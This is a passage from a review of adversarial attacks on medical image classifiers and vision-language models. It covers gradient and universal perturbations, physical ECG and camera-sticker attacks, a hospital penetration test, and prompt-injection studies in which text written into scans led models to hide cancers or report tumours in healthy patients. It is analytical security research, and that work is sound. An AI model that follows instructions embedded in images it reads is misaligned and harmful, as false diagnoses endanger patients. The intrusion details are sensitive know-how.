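An AUROC of 0.000 is much worse for the defender than 0.5. Two diseased images and two healthy ones make four pairs of one diseased and one healthy image. If an attack only scrambles the classifier's scores, the classifier will still rank about two of the four pairs correctly by chance, for an AUROC of 0.5. To reach 0.000, the attack has to make the classifier rank all four pairs incorrectly. Finlayson's white-box attacks did this across whole test sets, which amounts to the highest degree of control, where the attacker chooses the finding for each patient separately.

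The classifiers also gave their wrong answers high confidence scores. Under the white-box PGD attack, average confidence was 100 percent on all three tasks, compared with 90 to 96 percent on unaltered images. A hospital that sent only low-confidence results to a doctor would have caught few of these errors, if any.

The black-box attacks were less reliable. On skin images, the classifier still gave the right answer for 37.9 percent of the altered photographs, and a dishonest dermatologist using this surrogate would not have known in advance which alterations would fail. The AUROC of 0.071 suggests that many of the failed attempts moved the score in the intended direction but did not reach the cutoff.

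Adversarial patches do more than cover part of the image. The eye classifier had an AUROC of 0.828 with control patches from real images, but 0.000 with adversarial patches computed on a surrogate model. On chest X-rays, the control patches reduced the AUROC to 0.539 but left accuracy at 92.1 percent, probably because most of the test X-rays were healthy. A classifier that labels nearly every X-ray healthy will still have high accuracy on such a set, so accuracy alone would have hidden most of the damage.

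A patch works on images its designer has never seen, whereas a PGD alteration fits only one image. A single patch that pushed the model towards diagnosing disease in every image could not reliably produce an AUROC of 0.000, so the experiment must have also used patches that pushed it away from that diagnosis. An attacker with only one patch could force only one finding. The patch is also visible to anyone who views the image, so the attack is limited to settings where nobody views the images.

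### What makes an attack transfer

The surrogates in these experiments were unusually similar to their targets. Each surrogate and its target had the same design and the same initial ImageNet training, and according to Bortsova and colleagues, every earlier study of black-box attacks on medical images had also used the same training data for both models. An outside attacker can't count on any of these similarities, so Bortsova and colleagues varied them in experiments on retinal photographs, chest X-rays labelled with 14 abnormalities, and microscope images of lymph nodes that might contain breast cancer.

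The researchers used two network designs, Inception-v3 and Densenet-121. Some networks were pretrained on ImageNet and others started from random weights. To test the effect of training data, the researchers split each collection into two halves that shared no patients, then trained the target on one half and the surrogate on the other. The attacker could not query the target and aimed to cause any error rather than a particular finding. The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over both designs and two attack methods at an ε of 0.02.

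| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pretrained: no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different design, same data | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Neither pretrained: no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different design, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Same design, different data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
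| Different design, different data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The first attack on retinal images reproduced Finlayson's conditions and result. When neither model was pretrained and the surrogate had a different design and different data, the same kind of attack left an AUROC of 0.66. That would still be a serious fault in a medical product, but it falls far short of letting an attacker choose each patient's finding. Halving the surrogate's training data as well raised the AUROC to 0.80, so an attacker with few images would have even less success.

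Shared pretraining made the largest difference on retinal images. Bortsova and colleagues think it brings the two models' decision boundaries closer together, so that a change that moves an image across one is likely to move it across the other. This may be partly because pretrained networks of the same design start from identical weights. But pretraining also helped attacks between different designs, which suggests that the networks retain some features learned from everyday photographs. The pattern across tasks fits this explanation. Pretraining raised accuracy most for retinal images, a little for X-rays and not at all for lymph nodes, and its benefit to the attacker fell in the same order. On lymph nodes, attacks between pretrained models were less successful.

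Bortsova and colleagues tested whether private training data would protect a classifier from attack. They trained targets on a tenth of one half of the data, about 3,900 images in the retinal case, and attacked them with surrogates trained on the other half. The AUROC of a pretrained retinal classifier fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same design, and to 0.45 when it had a different one. Private data gave little protection there because both models had started from the same public network. The attack barely affected classifiers that started from random weights, but with so few training images their AUROC was only 0.61 before the attack, too low for a commercial product. Chest X-ray classifiers were less affected. With pretraining and a surrogate of the same design, their AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.58.

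More recent work has tried to improve transfer by choosing which part of the image to alter. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, reasoned that different networks rely on the same lesion to reach a diagnosis, so an attack on the lesion should work against many of them. Their program outlines the lesion and alters only the pixels inside it. A second network generates the alteration, using what it has learned from a surrogate about which features support the correct answer and how to disturb them. They tested the method on more than 10,000 skin images and 3,662 retinal photographs, using four standard networks in turn as surrogate and target.

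For classifiers with two possible findings, the method succeeded on average in 89 percent of attempts on retinal images but only 37 percent on skin images. These averages apparently include cases in which the surrogate and target were the same network, so the success rate may be lower when they differ. All four networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, the condition that had helped Bortsova's attacks most on retinal images. Finlayson's black-box PGD attack was likewise almost perfect on retinal photographs and weakest on skin. Three research groups have found retinal classifiers easy to attack through a surrogate, which is a concern because the field already has an autonomous product on the market.

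Li and colleagues also tested classifiers that grade retinal disease on a five-point scale, and reported an average attack success rate of 90.3 percent, counting any wrong grade as a success. A patient whose grade is changed from "severe" to "proliferative" still needs a specialist, so this figure does not measure how often an attack would have changed a patient's care.

### Shared components in newer models

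Many newer systems, called vision-language models, can answer written questions about an image or write a report on it. They often contain an image-reading component that its developers have released publicly. An attacker who obtains the same component, or a closely related one, does not have to guess how the target was pretrained.

In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) used this approach against six vision-language models. They took 1,000 images from public collections, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans and photographs of skin. For each image, GPT-4 wrote a false but plausible diagnosis, which their program placed as text on a blank picture. The program then outlined the medically important region so that it could leave it unchanged. It used four public versions of CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable lists of numbers, and altered ten square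 areas of background until these versions gave the image a representation close to that of the false diagnosis. The calculation also included a term that shifted the CLIP models' attention from the disease to the background.

The attackers had no access to the internals of the six target models. A language model scored each attack from 0 to 1 by how far it moved the target's answer toward a wrong but believable diagnosis. The average was 0.79 for InternVL, an open general-purpose model, 0.68 for BioMedLlama-Vision, a medical model, about 0.46 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.39 for MedVLM-R1, a medical model that reasons in steps before it answers. On a separate scale that also rewards similarity to the original image, the attack scored 0.408 against OpenAI's GPT-5. Ghosh and colleagues write that this is nearly double the best rival method's 0.225, but their table lists one rival at 0.330,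 so the improvement is smaller than they claim.

These scores measure how convincing the wrong answers were, so 0.46 does not mean the attack succeeded on 46 percent of images. Still, the results show that an attacker using only public components can mislead commercial models. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are general-purpose products, and nobody has approved them as diagnostic devices.

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, attacked a component of the target model itself, the image tokenizer, which converts a picture into a short sequence of codes. An encoder describes each part of the image as a list of numbers, and the tokenizer then replaces that list with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. Another model can classify the codes directly, rebuild a picture from them and classify that, or use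 them to answer questions. The researchers tested four public tokenizers on 256 images each from collections of chest X-rays, retinal photographs and pictures of skin.

Their first attack used full access to the tokenizer and the classifier, along with the correct diagnosis. Changes of a single brightness level out of 255 reduced the AUROC for rebuilt pictures to 0.013 or less with every tokenizer. The same altered images reduced the AUROC far less, to between 0.74 and 0.78, for classifiers that used the codes directly.

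The second attack used only the tokenizer's public weights, with no information about the diagnosis or the classifier. It pushed each part of the image towards a different codebook entry and as far past the dividing line as possible. This time, the rebuilt images remained usable, with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.92. The damage to classifiers that use the codes depended on the tokenizer. The AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.239 with MedITok, which was trained on medical images and had been the most accurate of the four tokenizers before the attack. It fell from 0.907 to 0.721 with UniTok, which has the same design but was trained on general images, and by less than 0.1 with the other two.

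Loughzali and colleagues also ran a control in which the attack pushed each code only until it changed. This control changed nearly all the codes too, but did little harm to the diagnosis. Evidently, many codes in the codebook have nearly the same meaning, and an attack does real damage only when it moves the description far from the original.

The researchers then gave altered images to LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model that reads images through MedITok. The changes were four times larger than before but only about four brightness levels. Only 1 percent of the model's answers remained correct, compared with 98 percent in the control. LLaVA-Med reported advanced diabetic disease in a healthy retina and called a malignant skin lesion benign. The test used only 20 images from each collection. The paper calls the model "deployed" but names no hospital that uses it.

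An attacker who could do this would disrupt LLaVA-Med thoroughly but not control it, because the method pushes the image's description away from its starting point without directing it to a chosen endpoint. In some cases, the model described a chest X-ray or a retina as an abdomen with a visible liver, which would alert any reader. To produce a particular false diagnosis, an attacker would have to steer the description towards a target, as Ghosh and colleagues did with their background changes.

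### Alterations that a doctor might accept

If a doctor may see the altered file, the change also has to look harmless. Finlayson and colleagues inspected their PGD alterations themselves and judged them imperceptible. Bortsova and colleagues compared original and altered images side by side at several values of ε. At 0.02, they could barely see the changes in retinal and lymph node images, but the changes were already visible, though subtle, on chest X-rays, because noise is harder to hide in grey, fairly uniform images.

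The difficulty of fooling a medical classifier depends heavily on what the attacker knows about it. An earlier study by Ma and colleagues supported the common claim that medical classifiers are easier to attack than classifiers of everyday photographs, finding that much smaller changes are enough. That study used white-box attacks, whereas in Bortsova's black-box experiments, the changes became visible before the attack reached full strength.

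It is hard to tell whether a doctor would notice the changes made by several of the newer attacks. Li and colleagues give the limit on their changes as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, a tenfold difference that could determine whether the changes are noticeable. They also put all the changes in the lesion, where a dermatologist looks. The background changes in Ghosh's experiment avoid that area but are fairly large, up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. Three medical interns rated 30 altered images of each type and preferred them to images altered by two rival methods, but a radiologist might have been stricter.

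In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) altered X-rays with a diffusion model instead of overlaying noise on them. A diffusion model is a program that learns to create images by removing noise from them step by step. In this attack, it adds noise to a patient's X-ray and then rebuilds the picture, guided by the phrase "chest X-ray image of *t* pathology", where *t* is an invented word with no fixed meaning. The attack adjusts the numbers that represent the phrase until the rebuilt X-ray changes the classifier's answer. These adjustments rely on gradients from the classifier, so this is a white-box attack.

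Pal and colleagues tested an attack on three standard networks. When the networks had to detect atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, the attack lowered the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.389 for DenseNet, from 0.756 to 0.565 for ResNet and from 0.678 to 0.403 for EfficientNet. When they had to look for 15 conditions at once, it lowered all three to between 0.44 and 0.49. Most of these values are close to 0.5, which is chance level, so the attack mainly made the classifiers useless, whereas Finlayson's attack, with the same access to the model, reversed their answers.

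According to the paper, the diffusion attack did more damage than PGD, but the comparison looks unreliable. PGD lowered ResNet's AUROC for atelectasis only from 0.756 to 0.745, while the cruder single-step method lowered it to 0.733. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that such studies check that a white-box attack with many steps beats one with a single step. PGD failed that check here, so Pal and colleagues probably ran a weak version of PGD.

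Pal and colleagues' most useful contribution is a clinician's review of the altered X-rays. The clinician's reading stayed the same in 95.9 percent of cases for atelectasis, but in only 73.8 percent with 15 conditions. In the other quarter or so, the diffusion model may have changed the visible signs of disease, so a classifier that gives a new answer for such an image isn't necessarily wrong. The review appears to have involved only one clinician, and Pal and colleagues call for several radiologists. It also measured only whether the diagnosis changed, not whether the reader suspected tampering.

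The same ambiguity affects any method that generates a new picture. *CoRPA* describes an attack that changes medical concepts in a patient's radiology report and has an image generator produce a matching X-ray. The attacker does not need access to the classifier's internals, but the new X-ray may show a different disease. If it does, the attack is closer to forging a scan, as people also do by inserting generated tumours, than to fooling a classifier about a genuine scan.

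### From research models to commercial products

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers feed the altered image directly to the network. Bortsova and colleagues state this as an assumption. They had shrunk their chest X-rays to 256 by 256 pixels, while a hospital's files are usually much larger. A commercial product crops and shrinks each file and adjusts its brightness before the network receives it. An attacker would have to alter the large file and ensure the changes survived that processing. This is possible if the attacker knows the processing steps, but an outsider may not know them.

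Some of the most impressive attacks work on images in memory but might not survive being saved to a file that an attacker could send. Loughzali and colleagues also attacked their classifiers directly, without a tokenizer, and brought the AUROC to 0.00 even with the smallest changes they tried, a quarter of one brightness level. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so rounding would erase most of these changes. Medical formats often store finer gradations, and larger changes would survive in either kind of file.

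The choice of test images can also make an attack look harder than it is in practice. For the pneumothorax task, Finlayson and colleagues compared X-rays labelled with a collapsed lung against X-rays with no finding, and left doubtful patients out of the healthy group. A fraudster would prefer borderline cases, where a small change to the image is enough to change the diagnosis. An attack built on a surrogate model that fails on a third of clear-cut moles might succeed more often on doubtful ones.

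An attack on a product in clinical use would settle many of these questions, but searches of PubMed, preprint archives and the wider web found no published adversarial test of a commercial diagnostic classifier cleared by a regulator. Manufacturers may have run such tests privately. The closest published work is *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images by deep learning based retinal image* (Shah, Lynch and colleagues, 2018). Three of the researchers worked at IDx, the company behind IDx-DR. The study compared retinal networks that go directly from photograph to diagnosis with a hybrid system that first detects individual lesions and then combines the results. The abstract does not identify the hybrid as the marketed product.

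Shah and colleagues found the hybrid system significantly less susceptible. According to a later review, *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, the attack reduced accuracy by 45 percent for the direct networks and by 0.6 percent for the hybrid. The review also says that the researchers had created the altered images using another direct network. That network has little in common with a set of lesion detectors, and Bortsova's results suggest that an attack should transfer poorly between such different designs. The hybrid may be robust, or the attack may have had little effect because it was designed for a different kind of network. Distinguishing between these explanations would require computing the changes against the lesion detectors themselves.

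## Laboratory experiments with reusable and physical manipulations

Projected gradient descent must be run separately for each image and requires access to the target model or a surrogate. This is practical for a clinic that prepares a few claims a week, but burdensome for an intruder who wants to alter every scan on a hospital network, and useless to someone who can reach only the camera. Researchers have therefore looked for alterations that work on any patient, and for ways to tamper with a signal before it is saved as a file. Models that process text as well as images have since made both much easier.

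### One alteration for every patient

A *universal perturbation* is a single alteration, *δ*, that causes errors when added to most inputs. The attacker sets a limit *ξ* on its size, written ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ξ*, and searches for a *δ* such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for most images *x*.

In the targeted version, the attacker picks a finding *t* and searches for a *δ* such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t* for most images *x*.

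The search starts with a blank pattern. For each training image in turn, the program computes a small gradient step that pushes the image towards the wrong finding and adds that step to the pattern, while keeping the pattern within the limit. Changes that help with only one image tend to cancel out, while changes that help with many accumulate. The finished pattern also works on images that the program has never processed.

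Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested the method on sorting skin lesions into seven types, sorting cross-sectional scans of the retina into four categories, and detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. For each task they trained seven standard networks, all pretrained on ImageNet. They used patterns with a magnitude of 2 to 6 percent of an average image's, a typical change of three to seven brightness levels out of 255. They judged the patterns almost imperceptible.

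Depending on the network, the untargeted patterns changed the finding for 88 to 95 percent of skin images, 50 to 73 percent of retinal scans and 49 to 82 percent of X-rays. Random patterns of the same size never changed more than 17 percent. Many of the errors fell into the same few labels. The Inception-v3 network, for example, assigned most of the altered skin images to two of the seven types. Similar errors explain the lowest figures for X-rays. Half of the test X-rays showed pneumonia, so a pattern that makes a network give every image the same label changes only about half of the findings. A single fixed pattern changed 82 percent of Inception-v3's X-ray findings, so it must have made the network label many healthy X-rays as diseased and many diseased ones as healthy.

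The success rate of a targeted pattern has to be compared with a baseline, because some images would receive the chosen finding anyway. Inception-v3 labelled 93 percent of altered skin images as harmless moles, but it also gave that label to about 66 percent of images under random noise. The melanoma pattern showed far more control, with 94 percent of images labelled melanoma compared with 12 percent under random noise. On X-rays, the patterns for "normal" and "pneumonia" both succeeded on 92 to 98 percent of images with all seven networks. Success rates were lower for some other combinations of pattern and network. The melanoma pattern reached only 40 percent against the network VGG16, and the pattern for a healthy retina reached 32 to 42 percent against four of the seven networks.

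An attacker who stores two such patterns, one for "normal" and one for "pneumonia", can choose a finding for each patient without computing a new pattern. Adding a stored pattern to an image takes almost no time, which would suit an intruder or an intermediary whose software already handles every file. Reusing a pattern is also a weakness, because anyone who compared a few altered images with their originals would find the same difference each time.

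The attacker still has to build the pattern, and Hirano and colleagues used the target model's own weights to do so. When they tried patterns built on Inception-v3 against networks of other designs, the untargeted ones changed about 45 percent of findings on skin images, 10 percent on X-rays and 2 percent on retinal scans. The targeted ones did no better than the baseline on any task, so an outsider with only a surrogate of the wrong design would gain almost nothing from them. The researchers also added their patterns to images already shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, so this attack, like most in the laboratory, avoided a product's own processing.

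Hirano and colleagues then tried adversarial retraining, in which developers continue to train a model on altered images with the correct labels. They built ten patterns, added them to half of the training images, retrained Inception-v3, attacked the new version with a fresh pattern, and repeated this five times. Retraining worked well against targeted patterns, whose success rate fell to the baseline for retinal scans and X-rays, and from about 95 to about 30 percent for melanoma. Against untargeted patterns, the share of changed findings fell from 70 to 13 percent on retinal scans but only from 92 to 82 percent on skin images. On X-rays it fell from 82 to 47 percent, but the retrained model classified most of the altered X-rays as normal, so a hospital would still miss the pneumonias.

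### Building the pattern without medical images

Hospitals keep patient images private, so the same research group tested in a follow-up study whether attackers could work without them. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, built universal perturbations from 100,000 everyday photographs. They allowed slightly larger perturbations than before, at 4 percent for skin images and X-rays and 8 percent for retinal scans. The table shows the percentage of test images to which Inception-v3 gave the chosen finding.

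| Chosen finding | Random pattern | Pattern from medical images | Pattern from everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 14.5 | 97.1 | 97.1 |
| Harmless mole | 64.1 | 97.9 | 98.8 |
| Abnormal retinal vessels | 26.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Healthy retina | 27.6 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Pneumonia | 45.0 | 97.8 | 60.0 |
| No pneumonia | 55.7 | 99.3 | 97.6 |

This works because of transfer learning, the reuse of pretrained networks. Training on medical images changes a pretrained network's weights surprisingly little. The model still responds to edges, textures and colours much as it did before, so a pattern that disrupts its response to photographs of dogs and cars also disrupts its response to images of skin moles.

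The one weak result in the table occurred because the X-ray model classified about 80 percent of the everyday photographs as pneumonia. The program updates the pattern only when the model does not yet assign the chosen finding to an image, so it could use few of the photographs. Some attacks on other networks also failed. For instance, the melanoma pattern made from everyday photographs had no effect on VGG16, although a pattern made from medical images succeeded 98 percent of the time.

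To test the transfer-learning explanation, Minagi and colleagues trained Inception-v3 from random weights, without everyday photographs, and doubled the permitted size of the pattern. Untargeted patterns from everyday photographs changed 50 percent of findings on skin images and 22 percent on X-rays, compared with 93 and 46 percent for patterns from medical images. This supports the explanation for skin images and X-rays, but on retinal scans both kinds of pattern changed about 75 percent of findings, so transfer learning cannot be the whole cause.

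The study shows that an attacker can do without patient data but still needs the model, because the method computes gradients from the target's weights. Minagi and colleagues consider this a minor obstacle and point to open-source projects such as COVID-Net, which detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays, but it is the main obstacle to attacking a commercial product with secret weights. The result matters most if somebody steals a model or a developer publishes one, since the attacker could then build the attack with pictures from the internet.

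### Tampering with a heartbeat

An attacker who tampers with a signal during capture bypasses every protection on the file, but has to work in real time and with imprecise equipment. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) built such an attack on an electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical activity.

The researchers modelled a service in which patients wear a monitor at home and a central classifier sorts each heartbeat into one of five classes, such as normal, S (a premature beat from the upper part of the heart) and V (a premature beat from the lower chambers). Before classification, software filters out frequencies outside 0.5 to 50 hertz and cuts the recording into single beats. The classifier, a published research model, was 93.4 percent accurate on test data.

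Earlier attacks on ECG classifiers had existed only in software, where an attacker can compute an alteration for a recording that is already complete. Here the attacker can't know the next beat in advance. Ono and colleagues therefore designed a short universal waveform, *a*, to add to any beat. In simplified form, their program maximised

average of log *P*(*t* | *b* + *a* shifted by *s*) − *λR*(*a*).

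The first term is the classifier's probability for the chosen class *t*, averaged over many heartbeats *b* and many random shifts *s*, so that the waveform works on different beats and without exact timing. *R*(*a*) measures how much of the waveform the filter would remove, and *λ* sets its weight. The researchers also limited the waveform's height, because a tall spike would make the software count an extra heartbeat.

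In simulation, the waveform for class S succeeded 65.4 percent of the time and the one for class V 56.2 percent. For the physical test, the researchers attached an electrode to the chest of a healthy volunteer. A laptop with a signal converter monitored the heartbeat for five seconds, scaled the waveform to match it, and sent out copies in the same rhythm. An ordinary audio mixer added them to the ECG before the target device digitised it. The researchers ran ten two-minute trials per waveform, with 40 injections in each trial.

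Very little of the effect survived. On average, the S waveform produced about five extra S beats per trial (12 percent of the injections), and the V waveform produced about three extra V beats (8 percent). Ono and colleagues suspect that electrical noise and imprecise scaling weakened the effect. The V waveform also moved about 45 beats per trial into an untargeted class, so it disrupted the classifier far more than it controlled it. The attack was also white-box, which means it relied on knowledge of the model's internals that an outsider would struggle to obtain.

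The researchers argue that a few successes could be enough for fraud, because three or four premature beats in a row can point to heart trouble and justify medication. But even without an attack, the classifier mislabelled an average of 11.6 normal beats per trial as S, more than twice as many as the attack added, so a dishonest doctor using it would have little need for the attack equipment.

Ono and colleagues consider hospital staff the most likely attackers, since they maintain the monitors and might learn how the classifier works. If another company runs the classifier, a staff member who attacks it is both a capture-side attacker and a submitter. A patient could also try to hide an arrhythmia, for example to avoid the cost of treatment, but the experiment tested only false alarms. The waveforms left noise that a specialist would notice on the ECG, so the attack works only if no specialist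 looks at it.

### Stickers, lenses and camera angles

A physical attack on phone cameras was much more effective. Oda and Takemoto (2025), in *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, put nearly invisible transparent stickers with a computed pattern on the cameras and tested the attack on skin cancer apps in public use. It succeeded in 50 to 80 percent of attempts across the apps, and melanoma images were easier to misclassify than images of harmless moles. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Skin cancer detection apps shown vulnerable to camera sticker hacks*, the researchers tested three apps and did not need access to their code.

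A capture-side attacker needs only a moment with the phone to attach the sticker, which then alters every photograph until someone removes it. A clinic that sends phone photographs to an insurer would have a motive, and could put the sticker on or take it off as needed. Other attackers are harder to identify. People who check their own moles have no reason to sabotage their phones, and a stranger who did so would endanger the user without earning anything.

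Researchers built the ECG device and the phone stickers. Finlayson and colleagues only proposed printing a pattern on an ophthalmologist's lens, and pasted their patches onto images digitally. Ono and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could hide a miniature version of their device inside a heart monitor and switch it on over a network, but they did not make one.

A submitter may not need a device. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* reports a test of networks on several photographs of the same lesions, taken without intent to deceive. All the networks were brittle, and the three remedies tested only slightly improved their handling of these natural differences. This supports Finlayson's worry about dermatologists who choose among several photographs. These dermatologists need some feedback from the classifier, or luck, but leave no trace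 of tampering in the file.

### Instructions hidden in medical images

Vision-language models can read any words that appear in an image. An attacker can exploit this through *prompt injection*, adding an instruction to the material that a model processes. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on images from 18 patients with obvious, confirmed cancers. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides.

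The researchers asked four general-purpose models to describe each image. In the attacks, they added an instruction to name the organ but say it looked healthy. They put this instruction in the written question, in the image itself, or in another image shown beforehand, and varied the size and contrast of the words in the images. The study covered 594 attacks. The table shows how often each model failed to report the cancer.

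| Model | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These rates combine conspicuous and hidden instructions. Tiny or nearly invisible words did about as much harm as large ones with GPT-4o and Reka Core. But low-contrast words lowered the rate to 33 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 percent for Claude 3 Opus, so these models probably often missed them. Clusmann and colleagues also asked a second copy of each model to check the first answer for malicious content, but this did not solve the problem.

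All 18 images showed cancer, so the study tested only whether an attacker could hide disease. *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) used ten models and 600 brain MRI studies to test whether an attacker could make a model report disease in healthy patients. When the image included a visible false radiology report, all ten models diagnosed a tumour in every healthy brain. With text that human reviewers could not see, the median false-positive rate was 84 percent, compared with about 41 percent on clean images.

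The attack also works on video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) added captions to 100 clips of surgery and colonoscopy. The captions imitated the display of a detection system and reported, for example, that there was no polyp. When the caption was present throughout the clip, average accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65 to 24 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A caption in only the first frame reduced accuracy to 71 and 44 percent, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers occasionally included a warning that the caption did not match the picture.

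Newer models are still vulnerable. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in April 2026 on close-up images of 26 melanomas and 26 harmless moles. Each attack added one word that contradicted the true diagnosis, "benign" or "malign", to a corner of the image or to the file's metadata (descriptive data stored with the image). Accuracy fell from about 60 percent to between 0 and 1.9 percent, which means the models gave the attacker's answer in almost every case. Their stated confidence hardly changed, and asking again produced the same wrong answer 98 to 100 percent of the time.

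One word was enough to control each patient's finding. But the models were already poor at diagnosis. Guessing would have been right half the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas on clean images. A model that is bad at identifying lesions may follow a written label more readily than a good one would. The researchers describe the design as a worst case because the attacker knew every correct diagnosis, but a dishonest clinic would only need to know which diagnosis earns it more money.

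### Why written words are enough

Unlike a gradient attack, a written instruction in an image exploits the model's intended ability to read text and act on it. The model receives the user's question and the words in the image together and cannot reliably separate trusted text from untrusted text. Anyone who can use an image editor can carry out the attack without computing anything. The same sentence can work on products from different companies because they all read English.

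In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) wrote false diagnoses on skin photographs and measured the effect on CLIP and two medical models of the same kind. The words moved a photograph's representation towards the false diagnosis, whereas neutral text of the same size, position and contrast had no detectable effect of this kind. This showed that the meaning of the words matters, not just their presence. The words also had to be legible to the model, and the effect rose sharply once the letters were 6 to 10 pixels high in the image as the model received it.

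Resizing can therefore determine whether an attack works. Paul and colleagues built a skin cancer system in which one component looks up similar cases and a language model gives the final answer. When the system first cropped the photograph to the lesion, the words stayed large, and both components gave the same wrong answer in 55 percent of cases. When it looked up cases using the whole shrunken photograph, they did so in 35 percent. A safety check that compares the two components' answers cannot catch these cases, because both components worked from the same altered photograph.

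Ordinary markings can have a similar effect without any attacker. EKFZ for Digital Health, a research centre in Dresden, reports that handwritten labels and watermarks on pathology images can significantly impair a model's judgement. Such labels are common on these images, according to heise online's *AI in medicine*. X-rays usually carry a letter marking the left or right side, and *Dyslexify* (2025) suggests that such markers in the training data may make X-ray models more sensitive to text. Rejecting every image with writing on it would therefore exclude much of a hospital's archive.

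Attackers of all four profiles could use hidden instructions. A submitter can add a different word to each claim. An intruder could alter images in storage or, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, on the link between an endoscope and the model. An intermediary could alter the files it relays, and Clusmann and colleagues note that a malicious browser extension could alter what a doctor uploads. A capture-side attacker might place a printed label next to a mole, although the researchers added the text digitally in these experiments.

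The threat depends on the kind of model in use. A conventional classifier that returns only a pneumonia score does not follow instructions, so an attacker would again have to compute pixel changes. The models in these experiments were general-purpose products or research systems, and Akbasli and colleagues note that none of their ten models had been validated for clinical diagnosis. Doctors and patients can still upload images to them, and an insurer could use one to review claims without calling it a diagnostic device.

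## Hospital penetration tests, software flaws and recorded intrusions

Laboratory attacks usually begin with the altered image already in the classifier's memory. In a hospital, an attacker who does not supply the images must first reach the scanner, the network or the archive. Researchers have shown that gaining this access can be easy, and in 2026 a real attacker took over a university server through its medical imaging software. But none of these cases involved an adversarial input sent to a classifier in clinical use.

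### An authorised test on a CT scanner

In a penetration test, an organisation allows researchers to attack its systems to find weaknesses. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, describe one they carried out in a hospital's radiology department. They got in at night, when cleaners had opened the doors, and connected a small computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the network that carries its images to the PACS. The installation took 30 seconds. Afterwards they could control the device wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

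The researchers scanned a medical dummy to check that they could intercept and alter the images. One copy of the scan went unencrypted to an internal service for viewing images in a web browser. The other went to the PACS over a connection that used TLS, the standard method of encrypting network traffic, but the researchers were surprised to find that this copy was readable too. Anyone who checked only whether TLS was on would probably have thought that connection was safe.

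Within 10 minutes, the researchers also had the usernames and passwords of more than 27 doctors and other staff, because the network sent login details unencrypted to many machines at once. An attacker might value these passwords more than the scans, since anyone logging in as a doctor may no longer need hidden hardware, and the access logs will show only the doctor's name.

Mirsky and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the hospital's IT staff and its PACS software supplier. They also learned that hospitals commonly leave PACS traffic unencrypted inside their own networks. Some scanners and databases are too old to support encryption, and some hospitals wrongly assume that a PACS with no direct internet connection doesn't need it.

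Because the device sat between the scanner and the PACS, an altered scan would have reached both the radiologist and any classifier, and the archive would have stored the altered version as the original. An attacker would have had to change both the web viewer's copy and the PACS copy, or the two would have shown different images. The attacker could insert or erase a tumour, as the CT-GAN program does, or add a universal perturbation computed in advance.

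To control a classifier, an intruder with access to the images would also have had to find out which classifier the hospital used and build an alteration that survived the product's processing. To learn whether the alteration had worked, the intruder would also have needed to see the classifier's results, perhaps by using one of the stolen passwords.

The test covered one hospital and required someone to enter the building, which many criminals would avoid. Mirsky and colleagues describe several remote attacks. An intruder could send a fraudulent email to the assistant who schedules scans, whose computer often has access to both the internet and the PACS, or get in through a partner clinic linked to the hospital's network. Taking over the PACS server gives access to every scan, while some other machines give access to only part of the collection. The paper also cites a report that attributed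 56 percent of cyberattacks on health care to internal threats. That figure is weak evidence about outsiders, because hospital employees are not third parties to a classifier that their own hospital operates.

Flaws in the imaging software make remote attacks easier. In 2018, a public database gained seven working exploits for PACS servers, and the US Department of Homeland Security disclosed flaws in one manufacturer's CT scanners that took little skill to exploit. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reports a recall of widely used imaging software over a critical security flaw. The recall alone does not show that anyone exploited the flaw.

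### Imaging servers on the open internet

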